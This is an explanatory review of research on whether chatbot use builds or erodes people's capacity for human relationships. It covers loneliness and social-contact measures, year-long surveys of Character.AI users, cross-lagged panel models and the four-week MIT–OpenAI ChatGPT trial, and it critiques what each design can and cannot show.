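# Measuring whether conversational AI builds or erodes people's capacity for human relationships

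## What relational capacities are and how studies measure them

Relational capacities are the abilities and dispositions a person needs to form and keep human relationships. They include listening, expressing empathy, resolving conflicts and seeking other people out. Most people develop and maintain them by dealing with family, friends and colleagues. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, many people have begun discussing their worries and quarrels with chatbots, and some talk to them for company. Researchers have been trying to find out whether this habit strengthens these capacities, weakens them or leaves them unchanged.

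The products come in two broad kinds. Companies market companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or emotional support. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, and some people also use them for company. JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, made this distinction in *AI Chatbots* (2026) but judged it of little use for making law because the risks come from technology and design features that both kinds share.

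To judge whether someone has become better or worse at human relationships, researchers can measure loneliness, social contact, satisfaction with relationships, or skills such as listening. Each has its own instruments, and any one can change while the others stay the same. For example, a man who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year about a quarrel with his sister might end up less lonely. He might also see more of his sister or less of everybody, feel happier with his relationships, or learn to hear out a complaint without answering back.

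### Four outcomes and their instruments

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. Psychologists often measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the third version, which Daniel Russell published in 1996, people answer twenty questions such as "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" from 1 (never) to 4 (always), for a total between 20 and 80. The score depends partly on what people want, so it can fall when a person finds company or when they stop wanting it. Chatbots make the score harder to interpret, because the question about companionship doesn't specify human companions. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may truthfully answer that they never lack companionship.

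How much contact a person has is a matter of fact, but researchers mostly rely on people to report it. James Lubben devised his Social Network Scale for older people. In the six-item version, respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same questions about friends. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), and a total under 12 out of 30 indicates a risk of isolation. In *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked nearly the same private-matters question about chatbots, with the same six answers. These counts change slowly, and a person could halve the hours they spend with every friend without changing their score.

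Reports of time are more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues asked people how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week, and offered six answers ranging from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. These bands are so wide that someone who drops from nearly two hours a day to just over one stays in the same band, as does someone who drops from eight hours to four. A week is also hard to remember accurately. In a daily report, people note each evening whom they met and for how long. This relies less on memory, but some people find it a chore and stop. With either method, an hour serving customers may look the same as an hour confiding in a friend.

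Satisfaction concerns the relationships a person already has. In the Relationship Assessment Scale, which Susan Hendrick published in 1988, people answer seven questions about a partner on a scale from 1 to 5, including "How well does your partner meet your needs?" The answers leave out the other person's view. The man in the example may be quite content with a sister who has given up arguing with him, and only she could report that she has given up.

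Skill is the hardest of the four to measure. Self-ratings are poor evidence because people who listen badly may not notice. Researchers can instead record a conversation and have others score it. In the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, a scheme from counselling research, trained raters listen to a stretch of talk, rate the counsellor's empathy from 1 to 5, and count the questions and the reflections, which are statements that give back what the other person has just expressed. This takes considerable labour, and a good score shows only that a person can listen while a researcher is recording, not that they do so in a difficult conversation with family.

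A person can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. A good listener who has just moved to a new city may be very lonely, and a tactless man with a patient family may be content. Two American polls from 11 May 2026 hint that people's views of chatbots also depend on which outcome they are asked about. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% of 496 adults thought that chatbots had eased their loneliness and 5% that chatbots had made it worse. But in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), 10% of another 504 adults reported that chatbots had improved their sense of connection and 16% that chatbots had reduced it. This evidence is weak because different people answered the two polls, and 40% of the first group had never used a chatbot, compared with 26% of the second. That gap is too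 wide to be chance alone, so the samples, or the way people read the questions, probably differed in other respects.

Some researchers combine several outcomes into one score. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by averaging responses to six statements, including "I feel lonely", "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" and one about having people who give support. An average is steadier than a single answer, but a gain in belonging can hide a loss of support.

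### How a chatbot could change them

The oldest suspicion is that time with a chatbot may replace time a person would otherwise have spent with other people. If so, daily reports should show a drop in human contact, followed by a rise in loneliness.

When a chatbot replaces help from other people, the change can be harder to notice because asking for help takes so little time. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word an apology might once have asked a friend, and such requests help sustain friendships. The hours he spends with other people may barely change while the number he feels able to call on shrinks. Zhang and colleagues point out that those other people also lose occasions for conversation and support of their own. A survey of only chatbot users will not detect that loss.

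A chatbot may also reduce loneliness by satisfying the wish to talk. People may then spend less time with each other, because loneliness is part of why they seek company. A researcher who measured only loneliness would record a benefit and miss the drop in human contact.

Chatbot use may also change what people expect from relationships. A chatbot is available at any hour and adapts its answers to the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who grow used to this could come to find the negotiation and give-and-take of human relationships tiring or unrewarding. If so, satisfaction with friends and partners would probably drop first, perhaps with no change in how often people see them.

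Chatbots can also help people relate to others. Someone too anxious or low to phone anyone may calm down by talking to a chatbot, and then make the call. Loneliness should then fall and contact with people should rise, whereas contact would not rise if the chatbot were merely a substitute for company. People can also rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot, get comments on it, and handle the real one better. Their scores on assessed conversations should then improve, even if their loneliness does not change for months. How much they learn presumably depends on the chatbot, since one that agrees with everything offers little practice in disagreement. These effects may also strengthen or weaken each other. For example, someone who rehearses with a chatbot but sees fewer people has fewer chances to use what they have learned.

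Social displacement is researchers' term for a technology replacing human contact, either by taking up people's time or by supplying help they once asked of each other. Early research on internet use gives reason for caution about such claims. In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to households in Pittsburgh and followed 169 people in 73 of them through their first one or two years online. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that people who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles and become somewhat lonelier and more depressed. The study had no comparison group of households without the internet. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) followed up with the original participants and found that most of the harmful associations had faded. In a new sample of people who had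 recently bought a computer or a television, internet use was generally associated with more social involvement and better well-being, though extraverts and people with plenty of support fared better with it than introverts and people with little.

One plausible explanation is that by the end of the decade many more friends and relatives were online to write to. The early finding was a poor guide to the later one, and the same could happen with chatbots. But the parallel is imperfect, because early internet users could write to other people. Zhang and colleagues, who include Kraut, stress that a chatbot can hold a person's attention without connecting them to anyone else.

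### Trials, control groups and effect sizes

Comparing chatbot users with everybody else cannot show which of these routes is at work, because people choose how much to use a chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more. Researchers call this problem self-selection. A randomized trial avoids it by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the condition.

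A trial's control group goes without whatever the researchers want to test, and its design determines what they can learn from the trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or, as a control, British policy debates. Both groups talked to a chatbot on the same schedule, so a difference between them reflects the subject of the conversations. Measuring the effect of talking to a chatbot at all would require a comparison with participants who did not talk to one.

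Researchers express the size of a difference in standard deviations (SD), which makes it possible to compare trials that used different questionnaires. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. The calculation is

effect size = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ SD.

Suppose a trial finds a difference of 0.1 SD in loneliness. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 1,182 people rated the statement "I feel lonely" from 1 to 7, and the SD was 1.87, so a difference of 0.1 SD is about 0.19 points. The average would change by that much if 19 people in every 100 moved one step, for instance from 5 to 4, and the rest did not move. On the UCLA scale, Russell found an SD of about 9.5 among American students, so 0.1 SD is roughly one point out of a possible range of sixty, which is equivalent to one of the twenty answers shifting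 by one step.

Nobody would notice a change this small in a friend, but it could still matter if it grew each year or if hundreds of millions of people used the product. An average can also hide large changes in a few people when many others did not change. Small trials tend to miss differences of this size because they lack statistical power.

Surveys without random assignment often produce a similar-looking number, the standardized coefficient, or β. A β of 0.1 means that people who are one SD apart in their chatbot use differ on average by 0.1 SD in the outcome, after adjustment for other measured factors. Because these people chose their own level of use, β doesn't measure how the outcome would change if one of them cut down.

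### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about half used chatbots, but far fewer used them for company. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Use for emotional support was more common among adults under 30, at one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). When Gottfried and colleagues asked about relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt.

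Three months later, researchers at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put the figure at 27% of adults who use the internet (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Most of the gap probably comes from what they counted, since their seven social uses include asking for advice on personal matters, playing out scenarios and amusing oneself. In Britain, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures are arguably the ones that matter for displacement, since a conversation or two a year can hardly replace a friendship. Most of this use involved general-purpose assistants; 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

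Figures for teenagers vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 77% of teenagers had ever used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but these figures cover any use at all. According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. That category includes both a pupil who asks ChatGPT for reassurance before a chemistry test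 and one who has no one else to talk to.

In the broadest survey, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since only about 7% lacked such a friendship, at least 26 of every 33 people who had used AI as a companion must have had one. These users were lonelier than the other respondents, but the Gallup researchers could not determine whether loneliness led to the AI use or resulted from it.

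## Year-long surveys of people who already use chatbots for company

A survey that questions people only once can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because users would be lonelier than non-users either way. That difference could appear even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, talking to a chatbot changes nobody's loneliness. Two hundred of the adults are lonely and score 50 on the UCLA scale, and the other 800 score 35. Half of the lonely people and one in eight of the others start using a chatbot, which adds 100 users from each group. A year later, no score has changed, but the 200 users average 42.5 and the 800 non-users 36.9. This gap of nearly six points, or about 0.6 SD, exists only because lonely people were more likely to start using a chatbot.

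In this town, loneliness led to the chatbot use. Researchers call this reverse causation because the presumed outcome is really the cause. Self-selection also covers cases in which something else causes both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A nurse on permanent night shifts may both talk to a chatbot and grow lonely because her friends are asleep when she is free.

### One survey of 1,131 Character.AI users

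In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adult users of Character.AI, questioning each person once. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". The researchers therefore measured companionship in three ways: people's main reason for using chatbots, how they described their chatbot, and the share of companionable conversations in the chat logs that 237 participants donated.

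On all three measures, people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. Those who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower than the rest, after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively they used chatbots. The difference is apparently in points on the 1-to-7 scale, since the model's starting value is 4.57.

Confiding in another person usually goes with closeness and better well-being. Among people who used Character.AI mainly for purposes other than companionship, greater willingness to disclose personal things to the chatbot went with slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08), but among those who used it mainly for companionship, it went with lower well-being (about -0.30). One possible reason is that people were confiding troubles they already had. In the chat logs, 61% of the conversations with the most disclosure involved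 emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers accept that low well-being may come first.

Across the whole sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. In the companionship group, heavy users were about as well off as light users (the coefficients, 0.30 and −0.31, nearly cancel). This finding is closer to a missing benefit than to a harm that increases with use.

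The results for disclosure and intensity rest on the 130 or so people who chose companionship as their main purpose. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers used people's own descriptions instead. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the companionship answer covered both seeing chatbots as a human-like means of interaction and using them to strengthen interactions with other people, so someone rehearsing a talk with his brother could have chosen the same answer as someone avoiding him.

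The data show signs of self-selection. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and more willing to disclose personal things to them. In a separate model that adjusted for how many confidants each person had, the well-being gap was 0.22 instead of 0.48. That model, unlike the first, did not adjust for intensity, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a smaller gap if part of it existed before people began using chatbots.

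Zhang and colleagues state that their data cannot establish causality. Stanford's own account of the work, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), is less careful and reports that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier "after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. The survey questioned each person only once, so it could not show which came first. Its models also predicted overall well-being, a six-statement measure in which only one statement concerned loneliness.

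### Four surveys in a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the details. The 2,149 people who answered at least one survey had an average age of 40, and half were in Britain. Each time, they reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations or seeking companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

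Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt over the same four months. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the following survey. The second was a broader measure of social connection, which changes more slowly. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

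In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that isolation is a feeling that comes and goes, whereas a sense of connection is closer to a person's self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. This is plausible, but the broader measure can change within four months, since it fell after people went through a breakup. A breakup is a much greater shock than some extra chatbot use, so the measure may be too blunt to detect a small effect. It is equally possible that there was no effect and that the result on the single question arose by chance. Even if both results are sound, significance on one measure and not on the other is weak evidence that chatbots affect the two differently.

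Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who don't commit to one test in advance have more chances to find a fluke.

Together, the two directions suggest a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. If the circle were strong and common, average use should have risen over the year, but it did not change significantly. There could still be a weak circle, or a strong one among too few people to noticeably change the average.

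Folk and Dunn did address one rival explanation, that an upheaval such as moving house or splitting up could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. They asked about such events and found that they did not lead to greater chatbot use. Slower troubles are harder to capture with a list of events. Someone whose marriage is going badly may ask a chatbot for advice in March, which counts as social use, and feel thoroughly isolated by July.

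### What following people over time can settle

The usual tool for a question that could run both ways is the cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each quantity from the earlier values of both. Leaving aside chance and other factors:

loneliness now = a × loneliness before + b × chatbot use before

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use before + d × loneliness before

The coefficient b indicates whether people who used chatbots more became lonelier than others who started with the same loneliness score. The coefficient d indicates whether lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. In the invented town, people who scored 50 still score 50 a year later whether or not they use a chatbot, so b is correctly zero.

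Real scores fluctuate, which can bias the model's estimate. Suppose Anna and Beth both score 40 in the first survey, but Anna usually scores 35 and has had a bad week, while Beth usually scores 45 and has had a good one. Beth is generally lonelier, so she is more likely to use a chatbot. By the next survey, both are back to their usual scores. If Beth uses a chatbot and Anna doesn't, the model compares a user whose score rose by five with a non-user whose score fell by five from the same starting point, so b is positive even though the chatbot had no effect.

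Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, objects to the model because it ignores stable differences between people. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects*, a preprint, tested the model on randomly drawn pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70, and almost always found evidence of a causal effect. Loneliness and companion use are a similar sort of pair, so the model would probably find an effect whether or not there was one.

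A more recent version, the random-intercept model, separates each person's usual level from the ups and downs around it. It needs at least three surveys. Researchers can use it to test whether Beth feels lonelier than usual after a period of using her chatbot more than usual. This is a different question from whether users are lonelier than non-users, and the two can have opposite answers. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, gives the example of exercise and heart attacks. People who exercise a lot have fewer heart attacks than people who don't, but any one person is at higher risk while exercising. Similarly, chatbot users could be lonelier than other people even if each of them felt a little better in the months when they used it most.

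Tracking change within a person removes every difference between people that stays fixed, such as temperament, upbringing or a long-standing lack of friends, but it does not remove causes that change over time. Say Beth's closest friend takes a job abroad. In spring the friend is busy packing and Beth talks to a chatbot more than usual. By summer the friend has gone and Beth is lonelier than usual. The chatbot use came first, and Beth is compared only with herself, but her friend's departure caused the loneliness. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, argue that the distinction between comparing people and tracking them is informative but does not determine what caused what. They add that an experiment can reveal an average effect by comparing different people.

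The newer model has critics too. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a preprint replying to Lucas, opposes using it in every case. One drawback here is that the model removes effects that built up before the survey. If three years of nightly chatbot conversations have already made someone lonelier, that loneliness is part of their usual level, which the model subtracts.

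Another way to reduce self-selection is to compare users with similar people who don't use companion chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this by following the Reddit posts of both groups over time, and also included interviews with users. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary by the Finnish computing institute HIIT, reports that the study covered two years and that long-term reliance on a companion for emotional support can pull people away from important relationships. A gap that opened after users took up chatbots would be good evidence that chatbots caused it if the two groups differed only in fixed ways, but people may take up a companion chatbot just when their lives are getting worse. Reddit posts are also only a rough guide to how often people see their friends, because they show what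 people choose to write about.

### Character.AI users a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of survey as for their earlier paper, then added a follow-up. They recruited Character.AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 answered again about a year after their first survey. All the participants had used the platform for over a month when first surveyed, and half for over a year, so the study did not capture any changes that occurred when they started. It also included no one who had never used the platform, so it can only compare heavier users with lighter ones.

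By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32) and to disclose more to it (β = 0.28), even after adjusting for how much they had done each before. Use that begins as entertainment may therefore become more personal.

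To connect this with well-being, the researchers fitted a path model, a chain of regressions whose coefficients one can multiply together. For intensity of use it has two steps:

1. People who were 1 SD above average in intensity at the first survey were, on average, 0.42 SD above average at the second.
2. People who were 1 SD above average in intensity at the second survey had well-being 0.08 SD lower than others with the same earlier well-being and the same earlier intensity.

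For intensity, the indirect association, which is the part of the link between earlier use and later well-being that runs through continued use, is 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. It was −0.02 for self-disclosure and −0.02 or −0.01 for companionship, depending on the measure, though the −0.01 was not statistically significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, −0.03 SD is a difference of at most 0.05 points. By comparison, earlier well-being predicted later well-being with a coefficient of 0.75. When Zhang and colleagues left out the people who had stopped using chatbots, the figure for intensity doubled to −0.06, which is still small.

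The second step in this chain relies on intensity of use and well-being measured in the same questionnaire, so someone whose year had gone badly may have been using the chatbot more for that reason. The time order is sound only for the link from use in the first survey to well-being in the second. The part of that link that did not run through continued use was also −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, which makes the total roughly −0.06. With only two surveys, the researchers could not separate people's usual levels from temporary ups and downs, so the case of Anna and Beth applies to this total as well.

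Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to check whether the timing of chatbot use affected their result. They replaced use at the second survey with mixtures of use at both surveys, plus random noise, to represent use at some point during the year. Use was still associated with lower well-being in every mixture, but the association weakened as the share of earlier use increased. This would happen if recent use did the most harm, but also if low well-being led people to use chatbots more.

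The earlier paper found higher well-being among intensive users. The follow-up found slightly lower well-being among them after accounting for how people had felt a year before. Both results can be right, since cheerful people may use Character.AI a lot and still become a little less cheerful than similar people who use it less.

### Less time with other people

*Living with AI Companions* mainly argues that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human contact. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding time spent with others in person to the path model. People who were 1 SD higher in intensity at the second survey reported 0.17 SD less time with others, and 1 SD more time with others was associated with 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplied together, these give an indirect association between intensity and well-being of about −0.02 SD. The figure was the same for companionship and self-disclosure.

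Reduced contact explained only about 30% of the association between intensity and lower well-being, since adding contact to the model changed the coefficient for intensity from −0.08 to −0.06. This does not support the abstract's claim that reduced contact "mainly" explained why engaged users had lower well-being. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, but narrowly missing the threshold does not mean that it disappeared.

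A greater difficulty is that the first survey did not ask about time with other people, so we can't tell whether the heavy users had cut down on human contact or had never had much. Three people could give identical answers at the second survey: one who stopped seeing friends because of the chatbot, one who started using the chatbot heavily after her friends moved away, and one whose depression kept her at home with her phone. The equation for contact also left out well-being at the first survey, so it could not account for people who were already depressed at that point.

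Time spent with others would predict this well-being score even if chatbots did not exist, because three of its six statements concern loneliness, belonging and support from others. People who spend more time in company will tend to score better on those. The study shows that people who were more engaged with Character.AI a year later also reported spending somewhat less time with others. Displacement would produce that pattern, but to demonstrate displacement, researchers would need to measure contact from the beginning and find that it fell after chatbot use rose, or change people's chatbot use themselves, as in a deactivation experiment.

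### The people who did not answer again

The study lost 743 of its 1,182 participants (63%) between the two surveys. About 700 of them were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers could not reach them. Over 90% of those still active took part again.

Leaving Prolific was not random, however. The people who returned had been less happy at the first survey than those who did not, and had used Character.AI less intensively. They were also more often single (52%, against 41% of the original sample). These differences make simple averages misleading. Average agreement with "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" fell from 4.50 at the first survey to 3.82 at the second, but some of that drop must come from the absence of many of the happier people.

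The path model can handle losses of this kind because it compares people who started at the same level of well-being. It is less reliable when losses depend on what happened during the year. Suppose heavy users whose lives improved got busy jobs and stopped answering the surveys, while those whose lives got worse stayed. Heavy use would then look harmful among the remaining participants, even if it had no effect.

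Zhang and colleagues tried to deal with this using the Heckman correction. They first used everyone's answers from the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return. From that estimate they calculated a number for each person who did return, which is higher for those who were less likely to. They then added this number to the equations for well-being and contact. The reasoning is that people who return despite being unlikely to probably have some unmeasured trait or circumstance that made returning easier, such as conscientiousness or a quiet year. If that also affects their well-being, the added number should account for the effect.

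This correction works well only if the researchers have a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The best candidate in their data is the number of Prolific tasks a person had completed before, which strongly predicted returning. It may be suitable for well-being, where the correction made almost no difference, but it is more doubtful for contact with other people. Among the participants who returned, those estimated to be least likely to do so reported more time with others. The correction treats this as a sign of some hidden trait, but a simpler explanation is that people who spend many hours on paid online surveys have fewer left for seeing anyone.

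## The four-week trial of assigned ChatGPT use

In the year-long surveys, people decided for themselves how much to use a chatbot and what to discuss with it. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran an experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether each person typed or spoke to it and what kind of conversation they had. Neither made a significant difference to how people fared. The finding that made the news was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up worse off.

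Seven of the eleven researchers were at MIT and four were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, though the finding that drew the attention was unfavorable to ChatGPT.

### Five minutes a day for 28 days

Everyone in the trial used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. One group typed. A second spoke to a version with a neutral voice and a fairly formal, professional manner. A third spoke to a version with an engaging voice, which was more expressive in wording and tone.

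The researchers crossed these three modes with three types of conversation, making nine conditions. In open-ended conversations, people could talk about anything. In the other two types, they received a daily prompt. The personal prompts resembled conversations with a companion chatbot, such as what people were grateful for. The non-personal prompts were closer to what people ask a general-purpose assistant, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

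A woman assigned to the neutral voice and personal topics would open ChatGPT each day, read her prompt, talk about it for at least five minutes and then answer a short questionnaire. She would also answer a longer one at the end of each week and complete surveys before the first conversation and after the last.

Participants used ChatGPT fairly little, averaging just over five minutes a day. The trial's roughly 300,000 messages work out to about eleven per person per day. Some people talked for far longer than others, which matters a great deal for the finding about heavy users.

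Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes:

- Loneliness, with an eight-question version of the UCLA scale.
- Social interaction with real people, with the six-item Lubben scale.
- Emotional reliance on the chatbot, which the researchers call emotional dependence. They adapted a questionnaire about dependence on another person, so it covers matters such as distress at being apart from the chatbot.
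- Problematic use, meaning use that has become compulsive or gets in the way of the rest of life.

The Lubben scale is an odd choice for a four-week trial because its counts of relatives and friends change slowly. When news reports on the trial mention "less socializing", they refer to a change in these counts, since nobody recorded the hours participants spent with other people.

### What happened over the month, and why it is hard to interpret

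On average, participants were less lonely but also less socially connected at the end of the trial than at the beginning. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of the trial and of a companion study by OpenAI, describes ChatGPT use as associated with less loneliness but also with less contact between people and more dependence on the chatbot.

Every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell how these scores would have changed without it. The changes therefore do not establish that ChatGPT eased loneliness or took the place of company.

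Participants' loneliness and social contact could easily have changed without ChatGPT. Both vary with the season, as noted in the summary, and a trial that ran from a busy holiday period into a quiet month would record a drop in contact whether or not participants used a chatbot. Patrick Shrout and colleagues also showed in 2018 that people tend to report more distress the first time they answer a set of questions than when they answer it again, so average reported loneliness might fall a little in any study that measures it repeatedly. A group that answered the same surveys without using a chatbot would have experienced the same seasonal and survey effects, so subtracting its change from the change among ChatGPT users would have isolated the effect of ChatGPT.

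Without that group, the trial can't show whether five minutes a day with ChatGPT makes people more lonely, less lonely or neither. So neither the fall in loneliness nor the fall in social contact is evidence that chatbots help or harm people.

### No detectable effect of voice or topic

The trial can support firm conclusions about differences between the nine conditions because participants were randomly assigned to them, and the season and the questionnaires affected every group equally.

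In a revised paper issued in October 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues reported that they had detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, which covered loneliness, social contact and reliance on the chatbot. The conditions did change the conversations, since both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently from one condition to another. In OpenAI's companion report, typed messages even showed more signs of emotion than spoken ones, which most people would not expect. The lack of a detectable effect therefore can't be explained by the nine conditions being the same in practice.

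A result like this is informative only if the trial was large enough to notice an effect worth caring about. A rough calculation suggests that it was, at least for the main comparisons. If the three modes had equal numbers, each had about 327 people. The margin of error for the difference between two of them, in standard deviations, is then about

1.96 × √(1/327 + 1/327) × √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between people's first and last scores. The last term appears because the researchers can adjust for where each person started, which removes much of the variation between people. If r is 0.8, a plausible value for a loneliness questionnaire repeated after a month, the margin is 0.09 SD. A difference that is not significant must be smaller than that, and the true effect could be larger than the measured difference by the same amount again. The trial would therefore rule out effects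 of voice on loneliness above about 0.18 SD, or somewhat under two points on the full UCLA scale.

The same applies to the three types of conversation. The trial is much weaker for comparing particular combinations of voice or text with conversation type, because each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people. For example, engaging voice with personal topics is the combination most like a companion chatbot. Comparing it with text and non-personal topics would miss effects much smaller than 0.2 SD and could rule out only effects above about 0.3 SD.

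The result is still useful. Over a month, at a few minutes a day, a warm, expressive voice made no large difference compared with text, though many people had worried it would draw users away from their friends faster. It might make one over a year, or for someone who talks for two hours every night, and the trial could have missed a small difference even at this level of use. All nine conditions could also have done the same amount of good or harm, because comparing the groups can't reveal an effect common to all of them.

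### Heavier users chose to be heavier users

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier at the end, relied on it more, showed more problematic use and had less social contact. The pattern held in every mode and for every type of conversation.

The researchers randomized the mode and type of conversation, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond a five-minute minimum. This finding about dose therefore lacks the authority of a randomized result. It is subject to the same self-selection as a four-week survey of people who all used ChatGPT.

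It does have some advantages over the surveys. The researchers recorded use as it happened instead of relying on people's memory of the past four months. They could also adjust for how lonely each person was at the start. That adjustment accounts for people who talked more because they were already lonely but, as in the surveys, not for people whose lives changed in the meantime. Someone who began talking to ChatGPT for half an hour a night after a breakup would strengthen the association between heavy use and growing loneliness, even if ChatGPT had helped a little.

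Two of the four outcomes are also linked to heavy use partly because of how they are measured. People who use a chatbot a lot will tend to score higher on a questionnaire about compulsive use, much as people who drink a lot score higher on one about problem drinking. The associations with loneliness and social contact are therefore more interesting, but they are also the ones that an upheaval such as a breakup could most plausibly explain.

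To measure the effect of daily time spent with ChatGPT, the researchers would have had to assign that time. They could have asked a random half of the participants to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty, then compared everyone in the two halves, including people who ignored the instruction. Those people would have made the measured difference smaller, but the two halves would have contained about equal numbers of people going through a breakup.

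The trial offers one weak check on the idea that heavy use does harm. If a mode led people to talk for longer, and talking for longer made them lonelier, the people assigned to that mode should have ended up lonelier. Fang and colleagues detected no such difference, but a mode that added only a minute or two of use to the average day would have produced a difference too small to detect.

### The paper of March and the paper of October

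In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported more complicated results. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones, and non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

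These findings came from regressions that included each person's daily use alongside their assigned condition. In effect, the researchers compared voice users with text users who had talked for the same length of time. Adjusting for daily use can undo the randomization, because people chose how long to talk after they were assigned a mode, and the mode may have affected that choice.

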